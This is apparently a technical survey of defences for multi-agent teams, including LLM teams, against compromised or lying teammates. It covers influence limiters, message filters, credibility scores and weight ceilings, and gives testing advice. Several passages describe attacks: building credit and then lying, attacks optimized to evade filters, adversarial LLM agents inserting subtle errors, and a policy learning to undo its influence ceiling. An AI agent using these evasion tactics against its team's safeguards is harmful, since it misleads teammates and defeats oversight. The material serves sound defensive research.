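
Let $d$ be the total damage the designer will accept and $n$ the largest number of false names an attacker can use. (Resnick and Sami write $c$ for $d$.) The starting allowance is $d/n$. Since a rater can never lose more than its credit, each name can do at most $d/n$ more harm than good, and $n$ names together at most $d$. This bound holds no matter how few raters are honest.

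As an example, let $d = 1$ and $n = 10$, so each sender starts with a credit of 0.1. In every round, the receiver estimates the probability that the answer to a yes-or-no question is yes. Without the sender, it estimates 0.5. The true answer is always yes, so the error is the distance between the estimate and 1. The sender is honest for four rounds and then lies.

| Round | Credit before | Message | Estimate | Change in error | Credit after |
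|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | Yes | 0.6 | −0.1 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.2 | Yes | 0.7 | −0.2 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.4 | Yes | 0.9 | −0.4 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 0.8 | Yes | 1.0 | −0.5 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 1.3 | No | 0.0 | +0.5 | 0.8 |
| 6 | 0.8 | No | 0.0 | +0.5 | 0.3 |
| 7 | 0.3 | No | 0.2 | +0.3 | 0.0 |

The sender reduced the error by 1.2 and then increased it by 1.3. Its net damage is 0.1, exactly the allowance, and it has no influence from round 8 on.

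### The information lost from honest senders

In the first three rounds, the limit also holds back good information. An unlimited sender would remove an error of 0.5 each time, so the receiver loses 0.8 in total. If the attacker could use 1,000 names instead of ten, the allowance would fall to 0.001, and the limit would affect nine rounds instead of three, for a total loss of about 4. Credit doubles with each correct message, so every doubling of $n$ adds one round.

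Resnick and Sami prove a general version of this. The Influence Limiter discards a total of $O(\log(n/d))$ information from one honest rater over all the items the rater ever rates.

The table stakes the sender's whole credit on every message, so a single honest mistake would silence the sender for good. The receiver can stake a fraction $f$ instead. A correct message then multiplies the credit by $1 + f$ and a wrong one by $1 - f$. If the sender is right with probability $p$, its credit grows at an average logarithmic rate of

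$$p \ln(1+f) + (1-p)\ln(1-f),$$

which is highest at $f = 2p - 1$. At that rate, a sender that is right 95% of the time needs about three messages to multiply its credit by five, and one that is right 60% of the time needs about 80. The rate equals the information that one such vote carries about the answer. A weak sender therefore stays limited for many more rounds, but each of its messages contains less that the receiver could lose.

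Resnick and Sami also prove that this loss is unavoidable in the worst case, where any equally robust system must discard information of order $\log(n/d)$ from every genuine rater. In their proof, the attackers rate at random, and no method can reliably tell an informed rater from a random one until it has seen many ratings.

Suppose 1,000 false names guess the answers to yes-or-no questions. Over the first three rounds their right and wrong guesses roughly cancel out, but about 125 names will have been right every time. If each of these then lies about a different question, the total damage stays within $d$ only if each can do no more than $d/125$. The Influence Limiter allows exactly that much, because three doublings turn $d/1000$ into $d/125$. A rule that treats all names alike therefore can't raise the limit on names with perfect records any faster. Resnick and Sami conclude that with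 unlimited false names, a robust recommender has to discard everything that genuine raters contribute.

The logarithm is small for a closed team that checks signatures. With five teammates and $d = 1$, even if all five might be compromised, a sender that is always right reaches full influence in the third round.

*Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* (Christiano, 2016) gives a protocol for a related problem, in which users repeatedly decide whether to interact with one another. The protocol limits the damage from each malicious or incompetent user. An honest user's worst-case loss does not depend on the number of users, though it can grow less than proportionally with the number of interactions. The guarantee holds for every group of honest users at once, which would suit a team whose members need different things from the same senders.

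### From raters to teammates

An agent team can use a sender's credit to set its ceiling. If the receiver measures error as the distance between the aggregate and the value it should have had, a credit of $C$ allows a ceiling of $C/(2R)$. With $R = 1$, a new sender's credit of 0.1 gives it a ceiling of 0.05. Five new senders would together get at most 0.25 of the weight, so agents in a new team have to rely mostly on their own observations.

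The Influence Limiter handles ratings in the order they arrive and compares the prediction just before each rating with the one just after, so a rater who copies earlier ratings gains little reputation. Teammates' messages arrive together, so the receiver has to choose an order for processing them, preferably at random. It could instead recompute the aggregate without each sender in turn, but the separate effects would no longer add up to the total damage. For example, if three liars together swing a vote by a wide margin, removing any one of them leaves the outcome unchanged, so each appears to have had no effect.

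The method needs feedback. If a false message sends the receiver west, the receiver may never learn that the target was in the east, and the liar keeps its credit. Resnick and Sami leave open a related problem, which arises because users choose which items they rate, as well as the question of how to combine evidence from several users. In a team, receivers could pool their records, but a compromised receiver could then falsely report that a colluder is reliable.

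The guarantee covers only damage to the current prediction. A false message can also mislead the receiver later, for instance by altering its hidden state, and the account does not record that damage. Resnick and Sami consider this threat more serious for recommender systems than for markets, because an attacker who knows the algorithm can work out how a rating will affect later predictions. Agents that all run copies of one network are just as easy to predict.

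A sender can also build up credit on low-stakes questions and then use it to lie on a high-stakes one. In the table, all errors count equally, so the team ends up only 0.1 worse off. If the question in round 5 mattered 50 times as much as the others, the lie in that round would do 25 of damage, after the sender had contributed 1.2. To keep the guarantee, the receiver has to measure damage by how much errors harm the task, so a message that could cause a loss of 25 needs a credit of 25.

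A good record is also weak evidence against an attacker that is waiting. A lower chance of compromise justifies a higher ceiling, but honest messages lower that chance only if a compromised sender would probably have sent something else. An attacker that takes over a teammate after months of good service inherits its whole record. Resnick and Sami contrast their approach with a voting rule that sets a fixed limit on each participant's influence, which discards more information but prevents participants from building up credit to use later. A team can combine the two by letting credit raise a sender's ceiling only up to a fixed maximum.

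### Comparing messages with what neighbors should see

A receiver can also judge a message by its content. *Gaussian Process Based Message Filtering for Robust Multi-Agent Cooperation* (Mitchell, Blumenkamp and Prorok, 2020) uses the fact that nearby agents see overlapping parts of the world. Unlike weights based only on agreement among messages, its filter also accounts for how much agreement to expect at each distance.

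Each agent compresses its observation into a message that contains a mean and a standard deviation for every feature. A Gaussian process, a statistical model of quantities that vary together across space, learns how strongly the messages of two honest agents should correlate, given their relative position. The receiver then considers three explanations for each message:

- **Truth.** The message fits the sender's position and the other messages as the model predicts.
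- **Plausible lie.** The message describes a realistic scene that has nothing to do with the sender's surroundings.
- **Implausible lie.** The message comes from a much wider range than honest messages do.

The receiver considers the combinations of explanations for the whole neighborhood, including its own observation. If it assumes at most one liar among six agents, there are 13 combinations. It uses Bayes' rule to assign each combination a probability. Its confidence in a sender is the total probability of the combinations in which that sender tells the truth, and it multiplies the sender's contribution by this confidence.

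The confidences lie between 0 and 1 but do not sum to 1. A message with full confidence gets the same share it would have had without the filter, which is 1/6 in a fully connected team of six. The filter can therefore only lower a sender's weight. To give an informed sender extra weight, a designer could let the ceiling rise with the confidence. The $2c_iR$ bound would then not hold, because the receiver computes all the confidences together and one false message can lower the confidence in an honest teammate.

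In one experiment, six agents each saw a 9-by-9 patch of a small picture and had to decide whether the picture showed an airplane or a car. One agent could be an attacker. The table gives the honest agents' accuracy.

| Attacker | No filter | With filter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 76.2% |
| Faulty, without a goal | 74.2% | 74.6% |
| Unaware of any filter | 50.2% | 75.2% |
| Stays within the normal range of messages | 54.9% | 73.5% |
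| Optimized against the defence in use | 50.2% | 63.5% |

The filter removed nearly all the damage from attacks designed without knowledge of it. Accuracy fell to 63.5%, about halfway between the normal level and a coin flip, when the attack was optimized to evade the filter. A simpler filter that checked each message without comparing neighbors fell to 54.0% under an attack optimized against it. The receiver must also allow for enough attackers. In a team of eight with two attackers, accuracy was 74.8% if the filter allowed for two and 57.8% if it allowed for only one.

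In a second experiment, six agents had to visit every free cell of a grid as fast as possible, and one of them tried to claim as much of the area as it could for itself. The score was the share of free cells visited after 58 steps, the time a perfect team would need to visit them all.

| Team | Area covered |
|---|---|
| All honest, no filter | 71.9% |
| All honest, with filter | 70.4% |
| All honest, no communication | 45.9% |
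| Attacker unaware of the filter, no filter | 44.5% |
| Attacker unaware of the filter, with filter | 64.9% |
| Attacker optimized against the filter, with filter | 56.5% |
| Same attacker, filter switched off | 52.6% |

Mitchell and colleagues report a 21% loss under an attack optimized against the filter, compared with 37% when the team has no filter. Switching the filter off under the optimized attack lowered the team's performance by only another four points. Most of the protection therefore came from the restraint the attacker needed to pass as honest, not from detecting its messages. Replacing the sum of messages with a median hurt the team more than the attack did, with coverage of only 50.9% even when every teammate was honest.

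Each check uses only messages from a single moment. Mitchell and colleagues suggest also using the senders' history. The receiver also has to know where each sender is. If it takes the position from the message, a compromised sender can report a position that fits the false information it sends.

### A learned estimate of reliability

*Robust Communicative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Active Defense* (Yu, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) proposes ADMAC (Active Defense Multi-Agent Communication), a system that compares each message with the receiver's own information. If an agent has already searched a location and found nothing, it can recognize that a message placing the target there is false.

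The receiver first turns its hidden state $h$ into a list of preferences $b(h)$, with one number for each possible action. It turns each message $m_j$, together with its current observation $o$, into another such list $g(o, m_j)$. A separate network, the reliability estimator, gives the message a weight $w_j$ between 0 and 1, based on the hidden state, the observation and the message. The final preferences are

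$$b(h) + \sum_j w_j \, g(o, m_j),$$

and a softmax over them gives the probability of each action.

Most policies pass the aggregate through further layers, where a smaller weight might not mean a smaller effect. ADMAC avoids this. Yu and colleagues prove that the probability of the action a message favors most always rises with the message's weight. Let $a_k$ be the preference for action $k$ without the message, $g_k$ the message's own preference for it, and $k^*$ the action the message favors most. The probability of $k^*$ is

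$$\frac{1}{\sum_k e^{a_k - a_{k^*}}\, e^{w(g_k - g_{k^*})}} .$$

No $g_k$ is larger than $g_{k^*}$, so no term of the sum grows as $w$ rises, and the probability goes up. If the receiver is undecided between east and west and a message adds 2 to its preference for east, the receiver walks east with probability 0.88 at a weight of 1 and 0.55 at a weight of 0.1.

This structure suits a ceiling because each weight depends only on the receiver's state and the message being weighted, so a compromised sender can't change the weights of its teammates. If the receiver also keeps every entry of $g$ between $-P$ and $P$ and every weight below $c$, one sender can multiply the odds between two actions by at most $e^{4cP}$. With $P = 1$ and $c = 0.4$, that factor is about 5. ADMAC has no such limit, and a message that the estimator rates as fully reliable counts in full.

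To train the estimator, Yu and colleagues first trained the team without attacks. They then replaced some messages with random vectors and others with vectors optimized to mislead, and labelled about 300,000 examples. A message counted as reliable if it favored the action the receiver would most likely have chosen without any tampering. Because the label describes whether a message helps rather than whether it is true, a false message can count as reliable and a true one as unreliable.

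The tests used three tasks with five agents each. The table shows the estimator's recall (the share of relevant cases it found) and precision (the share of its findings that were correct).

| Task | What messages provide | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food Collector | Locations of food that teammates need | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| Predator Prey | Help in searching a grid for a fixed prey | 0.87 | 0.84 |
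| Treasure Hunt | The location of a treasure that only the sender knows and cannot collect itself | 0.79 | 0.76 |

An attacker altered each message with a probability of up to 30%, using four methods not used in training. ADMAC finished the tasks fastest overall, ahead of a team trained under attack, a method that follows the consensus of its messages, and TarMAC. The consensus method was slow even without an attack, which Yu and colleagues attribute to it suppressing information that only one agent has. ADMAC did better with an ideal estimator that always gave the right label than with the real one, most clearly where the real one made more mistakes.

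The estimator was least accurate in Treasure Hunt, the task where communication mattered most. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that reliability is hard to judge when messages carry unique information. They also attacked messages at random, so the results don't show what one permanently compromised teammate could achieve.

### Credibility scores in language-model teams

Records can also help teams of language models. In Ebrahimi, Dehghankar and Asudeh (2025), in *An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring*, every agent starts with a credibility score of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. After each question the team receives a reward $r$ between −1 and 1 for the quality of its answer. A contribution score $g$ measures how much each agent shaped that answer, and the agent's credibility $u$ changes to

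$$u\,(1 + \eta\, g\, r),$$

where $\eta$ is a learning rate. An agent that contributed a lot to a bad answer loses the most.

If the agents don't talk to one another, an agent's contribution can be its Shapley value, which is its average effect on the reward over all possible subsets of the team. If they do talk, another language model reads the discussion and estimates each agent's contribution. A coordinator model then uses all the answers and the scores to write the final answer. Alternatively, the system averages the answers' embeddings, weighted by score, and picks the answer closest to that average.

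In the main experiments, three of the five agents had instructions to insert subtle errors. The agents were small models that are now old, and GPT-4o mini was the judge. The table shows accuracy when random pairs of agents could talk, and the gain over a coordinator that didn't see the scores.

| Model | School math (GSM8K) | Math and statistics (MMLU) | Research questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 47.5% (+8) | 35.5% (+15) | 52% (+51) |
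| Mistral (7B) | 12% (+6) | 21% (+9) | 86% (+14) |
| Qwen2.5 (7B) | 75.5% (+10.5) | 43% (+25.5) | 59% (+17) |

When the agents sat in a chain ordered by credibility, most results also improved, but Mistral lost seven points on research questions. When Llama agents did not discuss their answers, weighting those answers by credibility instead of equally added only two to six points. A plain majority vote beat the credibility scores on school math. Ebrahimi and colleagues attribute this to mistakes in estimating how much each agent contributed to complex reasoning, which distorted the scores and sometimes led the coordinator to favor an adversary's answer.

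The credibility scores depend on how good the judge is. Replacing GPT-4o mini with Llama 3.2 as the judge lowered Qwen's accuracy on school math by 54%. On 50 programming questions, which GPT-4o mini graded poorly, a single Llama agent solved 32% before any discussion, while the team with credibility scores solved 16% at best. Ebrahimi and colleagues note that using a stronger judge would raise the question of why it shouldn't do the task itself.

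Unlike the Influence Limiter, this system does not limit total damage. A newcomer's score is half the maximum, so ten new names, with a combined score of 5, outweigh four fully trusted agents, with a combined score of 4. An agent can also keep much of its credibility after repeated failures. If $\eta g = 0.2$, an agent with a score of 1 that causes three completely wrong answers in a row still has 0.51, slightly more than a newcomer. The adversaries in the experiments were not told to earn a high score first and exploit it later.

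### A first message that nobody can check

The hardest case is when only one teammate can see what its message describes, that teammate has no track record, and the receiver must act at once. For example, a car that has just joined the team might report a pedestrian around a corner.

The Influence Limiter limits a new sender's influence to its starting allowance. In the worked example, the sender's report moves the estimate from 0.5 to 0.6, or only to 0.501 if there could be 1,000 false names. The lower bound rules out giving new senders a larger starting allowance under the same guarantee.

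The Gaussian-process filter depends on overlapping views. If it models the scout's surroundings as uncorrelated with anyone else's, the truth and a plausible lie explain the message equally well, so the confidence stays near the value the designer set in advance, whether or not the scout is lying. Without other evidence, ADMAC's estimator can rely only on how often similar messages were helpful in training. A credibility score starts at 0.5. Each method gives a false report the same weight as a true one if the receiver cannot tell them apart.

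The receiver can still consider how much harm each kind of mistake would do. Suppose a needless stop does 0.1 units of harm and a collision does 100. A new sender with a credit of 0.1 has enough to cover one needless stop, so the receiver can brake the first time it reports a pedestrian. A false report that the road is clear could cause a collision, so acting on such a report would require a credit of 100. The same sender can therefore have a high ceiling for warnings and a low one for reassurance. A liar can exploit this only once, because a false alarm uses up its credit, but an attacker with many identities can do it once under each.

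This doesn't help when acting on a false message and ignoring a true one would both do serious harm, as in the StarCraft scenario where only the overseer knows where the enemy is. Receivers then need to trust the sender before the urgent message arrives. The designer can assign the scout's role in advance and have receivers check the scout's signature, or have every agent regularly report things that its teammates can verify. In the worked example, three correct reports earn enough credit for full influence. An attacker can pass the same checks, so passing them justifies raising the ceiling only as far as the team could survive a later lie from that sender.

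## Training and testing a team with a weight ceiling

A designer can add a ceiling to a team that has already learned to communicate, or train the team under the ceiling from the start. Adding it after training takes little compute, but the policy then receives aggregated messages unlike the ones it learned from. Training under the ceiling avoids that mismatch, but the scoring network may stop learning, and the policy may learn to cancel the ceiling's effect.

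### Adding the ceiling after training

In the running example, a ceiling of 0.4 lowers the aggregate from 0.82 to 0.10. If small aggregates during training came mostly from guesses, the policy may have learned to ignore anything below 0.3. It will then ignore the scout's report, even though the aggregate still has the correct sign. Further training with the ceiling in place can teach the policy to respond to smaller values.

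Adding the ceiling after training also has advantages. The designer can try every value of $c$ on the same trained team, and the policy has had no chance to learn to compensate for the limit. It therefore makes sense to cap a trained team first, measure the drop in performance, and train under the ceiling only if the drop is too large.

*BARD-MARL* (2026) describes a harsher limit that also works without retraining. Its agents are traffic lights in a simulated grid of 25 intersections. A detector flags suspicious neighbors, and the software cuts them off completely by setting their entries in the attention mask to zero. The paper reports the detector's accuracy separately from the effect on traffic, because identifying the right agent does not guarantee that traffic improves. A test of a ceiling should likewise check separately that no weight exceeds $c$ and that the team does better under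 attack.

### Scores that stop learning

Under constrained softmax, no gradient flows through the score of a sender at the ceiling. This is harmless if that sender is the scout, which can't get more weight anyway, but it is a problem if the wrong sender is at the ceiling.

Suppose an irrelevant sender scores 4, the scout scores 1, and the other three senders score 1, 0 and 0. With a cap of $c = 0.4$, the irrelevant sender has a weight of 0.40 and the scout has a weight of 0.22. Training can raise the scout's score, and when that score reaches about 2.2, the scout's weight is also 0.40. After that, neither score gets a gradient, and the irrelevant sender keeps 40% of the weight. Ordinary softmax would continue to shift weight towards the scout.

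The score may still change, because one network usually scores all senders and gradients from other time steps keep updating it. The irrelevant sender's value also still gets a gradient, so the sender can learn to send something close to zero, as CommNet's agents did.

The problem gets worse as the ceiling approaches $1/n$. If only one sender is below the ceiling, its weight is fixed as the remainder after the others, so no score gets a gradient. With three senders and a ceiling of 0.4, this happens whenever two are at the ceiling. At $c = 1/n$, the scoring network never learns anything.

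A designer can keep the scores learning in several ways, each with a cost:

- **Lower the ceiling gradually.** Training starts at $c = 1$ and ends at the chosen value. The policy first learns to expect large aggregates and later has to adjust.
- **Vary the ceiling between episodes.** Some episodes run with a loose ceiling, so the scores get gradients there. The policy has to handle aggregates of different sizes, which can slow training.
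- **Use a substitute gradient.** The receiver computes the aggregate from the capped weights, but training updates the scores as if they had gone through ordinary softmax. In the running example, this restores a derivative of 0.11 for sender 1. Because the capped weight never responds, training may keep pushing the scout's score upwards, so the scores need a bound.

### A policy that multiplies the capped message

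In a simple example, a scout sends +1 while its teammates send zeros. Without a ceiling, the scout gets almost all the weight, and the aggregate is close to 1. With a ceiling of $c = 0.4$, the aggregate is 0.4. A policy trained under this ceiling can learn to multiply the aggregate by $1/c = 2.5$, which brings it back to 1. The scout, or an attacker in its place, then affects the action as much as it would without the ceiling.

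The next table shows when this matters. The receiver adds the aggregate to a number summarizing its own observation and walks east if the total is positive. The target is in the east in every row.

| Messages | Own observation | Total, no ceiling | Total, ceiling of 0.4 | Total, ceiling of 0.4 and aggregate × 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest scout sends +1 | −0.6 | 0.4 | −0.2 | 0.4 |
| Compromised scout sends −1 | 0.6 | −0.4 | 0.2 | −0.4 |
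| Honest scout sends +1, a compromised sender outscores it and sends −1 | 0.6 | −0.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

In the first two rows, multiplying the aggregate gives the same result as having no ceiling, because the policy's sensitivity rises from $L$ to $L/c$ and one sender can then move an action value by $2(L/c)cR = 2LR$. In the last row the ceiling still works, because the multiplication enlarges the honest message as much as the false one. A ceiling therefore still keeps a false message from outweighing honest teammates' messages, but it can stop protecting the receiver's own observation.

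Ordinary training encourages this. If every teammate is honest during training, the receiver sees the case in the first row but never the one in the second, and multiplying the aggregate raises its reward.

To prevent this, the designer has to bound the values inside the receiver. Otherwise the network can produce a value of 2.5 instead of 1 and get the same effect before the weights apply. The designer also has to limit the policy's sensitivity to the aggregate, for example by rescaling its weight matrices after every update so that together they can't stretch an input by more than a fixed factor. The first row of the table shows the drawback of this limit. When it is set to 1, the receiver walks west even though the scout is right.

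The policy can still get around these limits by multiplying its own observation by 0.4 instead of multiplying the aggregate by 2.5. The totals in the first two rows are then 0.16 and −0.16, so the receiver makes the same decisions as it would without a ceiling. This also shrinks the gaps between action values, so the run-time margin check certifies fewer decisions. A falling certification rate can therefore reveal the problem.

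Including compromised senders in the training episodes directly removes the incentive to rely fully on one teammate. In the example, relying fully on the scout benefits the team only if the first row comes up more often than the second. Real attacks are rare, so training with a realistic share of them would still favor full reliance on the scout. The designer therefore has to include more attacks than the team is likely to face.

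Training against attackers is not reliable enough to replace the limits. In *Certifiably Robust Policy Learning against Adversarial Communication in Multi-agent Systems*, Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2022) alternated between training agents and training attackers that could replace whole messages. The resulting agents were no more robust than agents without a defence. Under strong attacks, both groups sometimes did worse than agents that didn't communicate.

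### DMAC: training a team to use more channels

Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Multi-agent Communication Based on Decentralization-Oriented Adversarial Training*, propose the main alternative to a ceiling. They studied T2MAC and I2C, two systems in which agents learn whether to communicate with each teammate. In T2MAC, 30% of the channels between pairs of agents carried nearly 70% of the communication. Losing those few channels can ruin such a team's performance.

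Their method, DMAC, retrains the team against an adversary that cuts channels:

1. For every pair of agents, a small masking agent decides at each time step whether to cut the channel between them. A team of nine has 36 such pairs.
2. Each masking agent sees both agents' observations and a summary of their neighbors, in which closer neighbors count more.
3. The adversary earns more when the team's reward is lower and when it cuts fewer channels. It therefore learns which channels matter most and doesn't simply cut them all.
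4. The team trains with these cuts and has to find other ways to share information.

Ma and colleagues tested DMAC on a StarCraft battle with nine agents, a navigation task with seven, a traffic junction with ten cars and a predator-prey game with eight predators. The attacker in the table learned to minimize the team's reward by changing messages. The numbers are the share of episodes in which the team completed its task.

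| Team | StarCraft | Navigation | Traffic | Predator-prey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T2MAC, no attack | 81.2% | 87.4% | 91.7% | 88.6% |
| T2MAC with DMAC, no attack | 83.7% | 89.5% | 93.8% | 90.7% |
| T2MAC, under attack | 27.8% | 30.1% | 45.8% | 37.9% |
| T2MAC with DMAC, under attack | 60.4% | 62.7% | 70.4% | 66.3% |

DMAC roughly doubled the success rate under attack on two tasks and also helped slightly without an attack. The results for I2C were similar, with success under attack rising from 22–38% to 58–67%. Training with missing messages also helped against false ones, probably because a team that can manage without any one message loses less when that message is wrong.

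DMAC puts no hard limit on any sender's influence. In the StarCraft task, it lowered the communication frequency of T2MAC's busiest channel only from 47.3 to 42.5, while the quietest channel's frequency rose from 8.2 to 15.2. These figures measure how often two agents communicate, not how much weight a receiver gives each message, so one message on a rarely used channel could still determine the receiver's action.

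The method also needs more than one source for the same information. None of the four tasks centers on a single informed agent. If only the scout knows where the target is, cutting its channel can teach the team to search without the scout but can't provide another source. Where observations overlap, DMAC and a ceiling complement each other, because DMAC reduces how often the team needs a dominant sender and the ceiling limits such a sender's influence at run time.

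### AME: voting over subsets of messages

Sun and colleagues' own defence, Ablated Message Ensemble (AME), is a useful comparison because it comes with a guarantee. During training, each agent sees only $k$ randomly chosen messages at each step. At run time, the agent computes an action for every subset of $k$ messages and takes the most common action. If actions are continuous, such as an acceleration, it takes the median of each coordinate.

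With five senders and $k = 2$, there are ten pairs of messages, and each sender appears in four of them. A compromised sender can therefore change at most four of the ten votes. If an action gets five votes or more, at least one pair of honest messages also supports it. In general, each sender affects a share $k/n$ of the votes, which plays the same role as a ceiling. With $A$ attackers among $n$ senders, the winning action needs more than

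$$\binom{n}{k} - \binom{n-A}{k}$$

votes. For continuous actions, more than half of the subsets must be free of attackers. With eight senders and two attackers, 15 of the 28 pairs are free of attackers, but only 20 of the 56 triples are, so $k$ can't be larger than 2.

Sun and colleagues used $k = 2$ in a food-gathering game with nine agents and an inventory task with ten. Reward stayed close to its normal level with one or two compromised senders. AME still did better than the undefended agents with three, which is more than the guarantee covers. Larger subsets improved results when there was no attack but worsened them under attack. The method needs one pass through the policy for each subset, or 36 passes with nine senders.

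The guarantee covers only actions that some honest subset would support. In a team with one scout, a pair of honest messages without the scout's may support a bad action. Suppose the scout's four teammates send zeros. The six pairs without the scout are identical, so they all vote for the same action and outvote the scout's four pairs whenever the two groups disagree. The scout is in four of the ten pairs, and a ceiling of 0.4 gives it the same 40% share but keeps its message in the aggregate with the right sign.

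In *Towards High Semantic Fidelity*, Song, Yao and colleagues (2026) show how large this loss in performance can be. They added AME to MAIC, a system in which agents send one another action suggestions. Their version dropped one or two messages and voted over ten random subsets. On a StarCraft task, adding AME barely lowered the success rate, from 78.8% to 77.8%. On a version of Hallway, a small task in which every message is essential, success fell from 100% to 5.3% without any attack.

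AME's protection also varies between studies. In Ma and colleagues' experiments, it raised T2MAC's success under attack by only 3 to 12 points, much less than DMAC did. Agents in Sun and colleagues' two main tasks shared their observations through a fixed protocol, whereas T2MAC's agents choose whom to talk to, which may leave less overlap between messages for a vote to use.

### Testing a range of ceilings

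No published study appears to vary an explicit per-sender ceiling in learned communication and measure the results. The closest work is a calculation in *Predictive Maps of Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026) for a star-shaped team of language models in which one outer agent inflates its weight at the center. With four outer agents, the condition number (a measure of how much a calculation can magnify errors) could rise from 28.6 to at most 98.5. Limiting all outer agents to equal influence brings it back to 28.6. But equal influence is the lowest possible ceiling, $1/n$, and the paper does not try any value in between, so designers have to test a range of ceilings themselves.

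With five senders, ceilings of 1, 0.6, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2 cover every range of values that produces different voting results. The tester should apply each ceiling to a team trained without a ceiling and to a team trained with that ceiling, and measure each team's reward in four situations.

| Situation | What it measures | Compare with |
|---|---|---|
| All teammates honest | The everyday cost of the ceiling | The same team without a ceiling |
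| Honest team with one informed sender | The cost when one message decides | Scout episodes without a ceiling |
| Informed sender honest, another sender compromised | Whether the honest message still gets through | A team without a ceiling, facing its own attacker |
| Compromised sender in the informed sender's place | How well the receiver manages on its own | A team trained without communication |

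The informed role should rotate among the agents. If the same agent always has the information, the network may learn during training to give that agent's messages a high weight whatever they contain, and testing won't show what happens when another agent has the information.

Detecting a small loss takes many episodes. In the earlier example with one expert, a ceiling between 1/3 and 1/2 lowered accuracy from 95.0% to 93.2%. The tester needs about 1,400 episodes at each ceiling before a gap of that size is twice its standard error. Training runs also differ, so each ceiling needs several runs. Sun and colleagues averaged over five runs, and Song and colleagues averaged over four.

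Besides reward, the tester should record how often each sender's weight is at the ceiling and how much the action values shift when one message changes. If the policy doesn't compensate for the ceiling, the largest shift should shrink roughly in proportion to $c$. If the largest shift is as large at $c = 0.4$ as without a ceiling, the policy has learned to compensate by scaling up the aggregate.

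### Random faults first, then an adaptive attacker

Simple faults are a good start because they are easy to set up and expose programming errors. The tester can make one sender repeat an old message, send zeros or send random values within the normal range. In their inventory task, Sun and colleagues also permuted, swapped and flipped the reported demand.

Other tests degrade every message. Song and colleagues added random noise, and Pina and colleagues used lossy compression. These tests have no single bad sender for a ceiling to limit, and the ceiling can even hurt. In the running example, suppose only the scout has something to report and every value carries equal, independent noise. The ceiling of 0.4 lowers the scout's contribution from 0.88 to 0.40, but the noise falls only from 0.88 to 0.52 of its original size. Multiplying the aggregate afterwards doesn't help, because it multiplies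 the noise too.

A team that survives random faults may still fail against an attacker who adapts to its defence. Xue and colleagues warn that a message filter can quickly lose its effect once attackers know about it and adjust. They therefore train attackers and filters against each other and keep earlier versions of both, so that new filters still work against old attacks. A tester can do the same by training a new attacker for every ceiling and rerunning the old ones after every change to the team. The team's worst result is the one to report, since any single attacker may have trained badly.

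The ceiling can make an attacker look weaker than it is. Some attacks follow the gradient of the victim's network, but when a sender's weight is at the ceiling, the gradient through its score is zero. Such an attack may fail only because it lacks that gradient. The test therefore needs at least one attacker that learns from the reward alone, as Sun and colleagues' attacker does.

The choice of sender also affects the result. In the 2026 attack study by Standen and colleagues, attacking the messages ranked as having the most effect on the victim's choices did at least as much damage as attacking random ones in 29 of 30 scenarios. A test that corrupts a random teammate therefore probably underestimates the harm. The tester should place the compromised sender in each position in turn and report the worst result alongside the average.

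Standen and colleagues' results also show why a test should measure the harm an attack does as well as how many actions it changes. In their larger traffic task, where agents shared their observations, one attack changed the victim's action in every step it targeted, but collisions stayed at 0.17 per episode, close to the normal 0.14. Another attack changed the action in 96% of the steps it targeted and raised collisions to 22 per episode. Both attacks were active in about three quarters of all steps, but at different moments. Some changes did no harm because the new action was just as good as the original.

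More frequent attacks weren't always more harmful. One attack caused about 12 collisions per episode when it was active in a quarter of the steps, 18 at half, and 14 at three quarters. A tester who tries only constant corruption could miss the most harmful pattern. These agents didn't use attention, so the results can help testers decide what to measure, but they don't indicate how much harm to expect under a weight ceiling.

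### Warning signs

| What the tester sees | Likely cause | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Lower ceilings cost the honest team nothing, and a compromised scout does as much harm as before | The policy multiplies the aggregate or plays down its own observation | Measure the policy's sensitivity and limit it |
| All ceilings give identical results | No sender reaches the ceiling, or messages reach the policy by another path | Record the weights and trace every input |
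| An irrelevant sender stays at the ceiling throughout training | Its score gets no gradient | Start with a looser ceiling and lower it gradually |
| Reward drops when the designer adds the ceiling and recovers with further training | The policy had learned from larger aggregates | Continue training with the ceiling in place |
| The average is good, but scout episodes go badly | The ceiling is too low for a single informed sender | Report scout episodes separately and reconsider $c$ |
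| Random faults do more harm than the trained attacker | The attacker trained badly or had no gradient to follow | Train several attackers, including one that uses only the reward |
| The team does worse under attack than a team without communication | The receiver relies too much on messages | Reserve a share of the weight for its own observation |
| Reward rises under attack | The team had settled on a poor strategy | Train the team further before testing the ceiling |

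Standen and colleagues found that several infrequent attacks raised the average reward in their navigation task from 1.56 to about 2.0. They suspect that the agents were stuck in a poor strategy and that the forced mistakes got them out of it. A tester who ran only those attacks could have concluded that the team was robust, although more frequent attacks lowered its reward to about 0.5.
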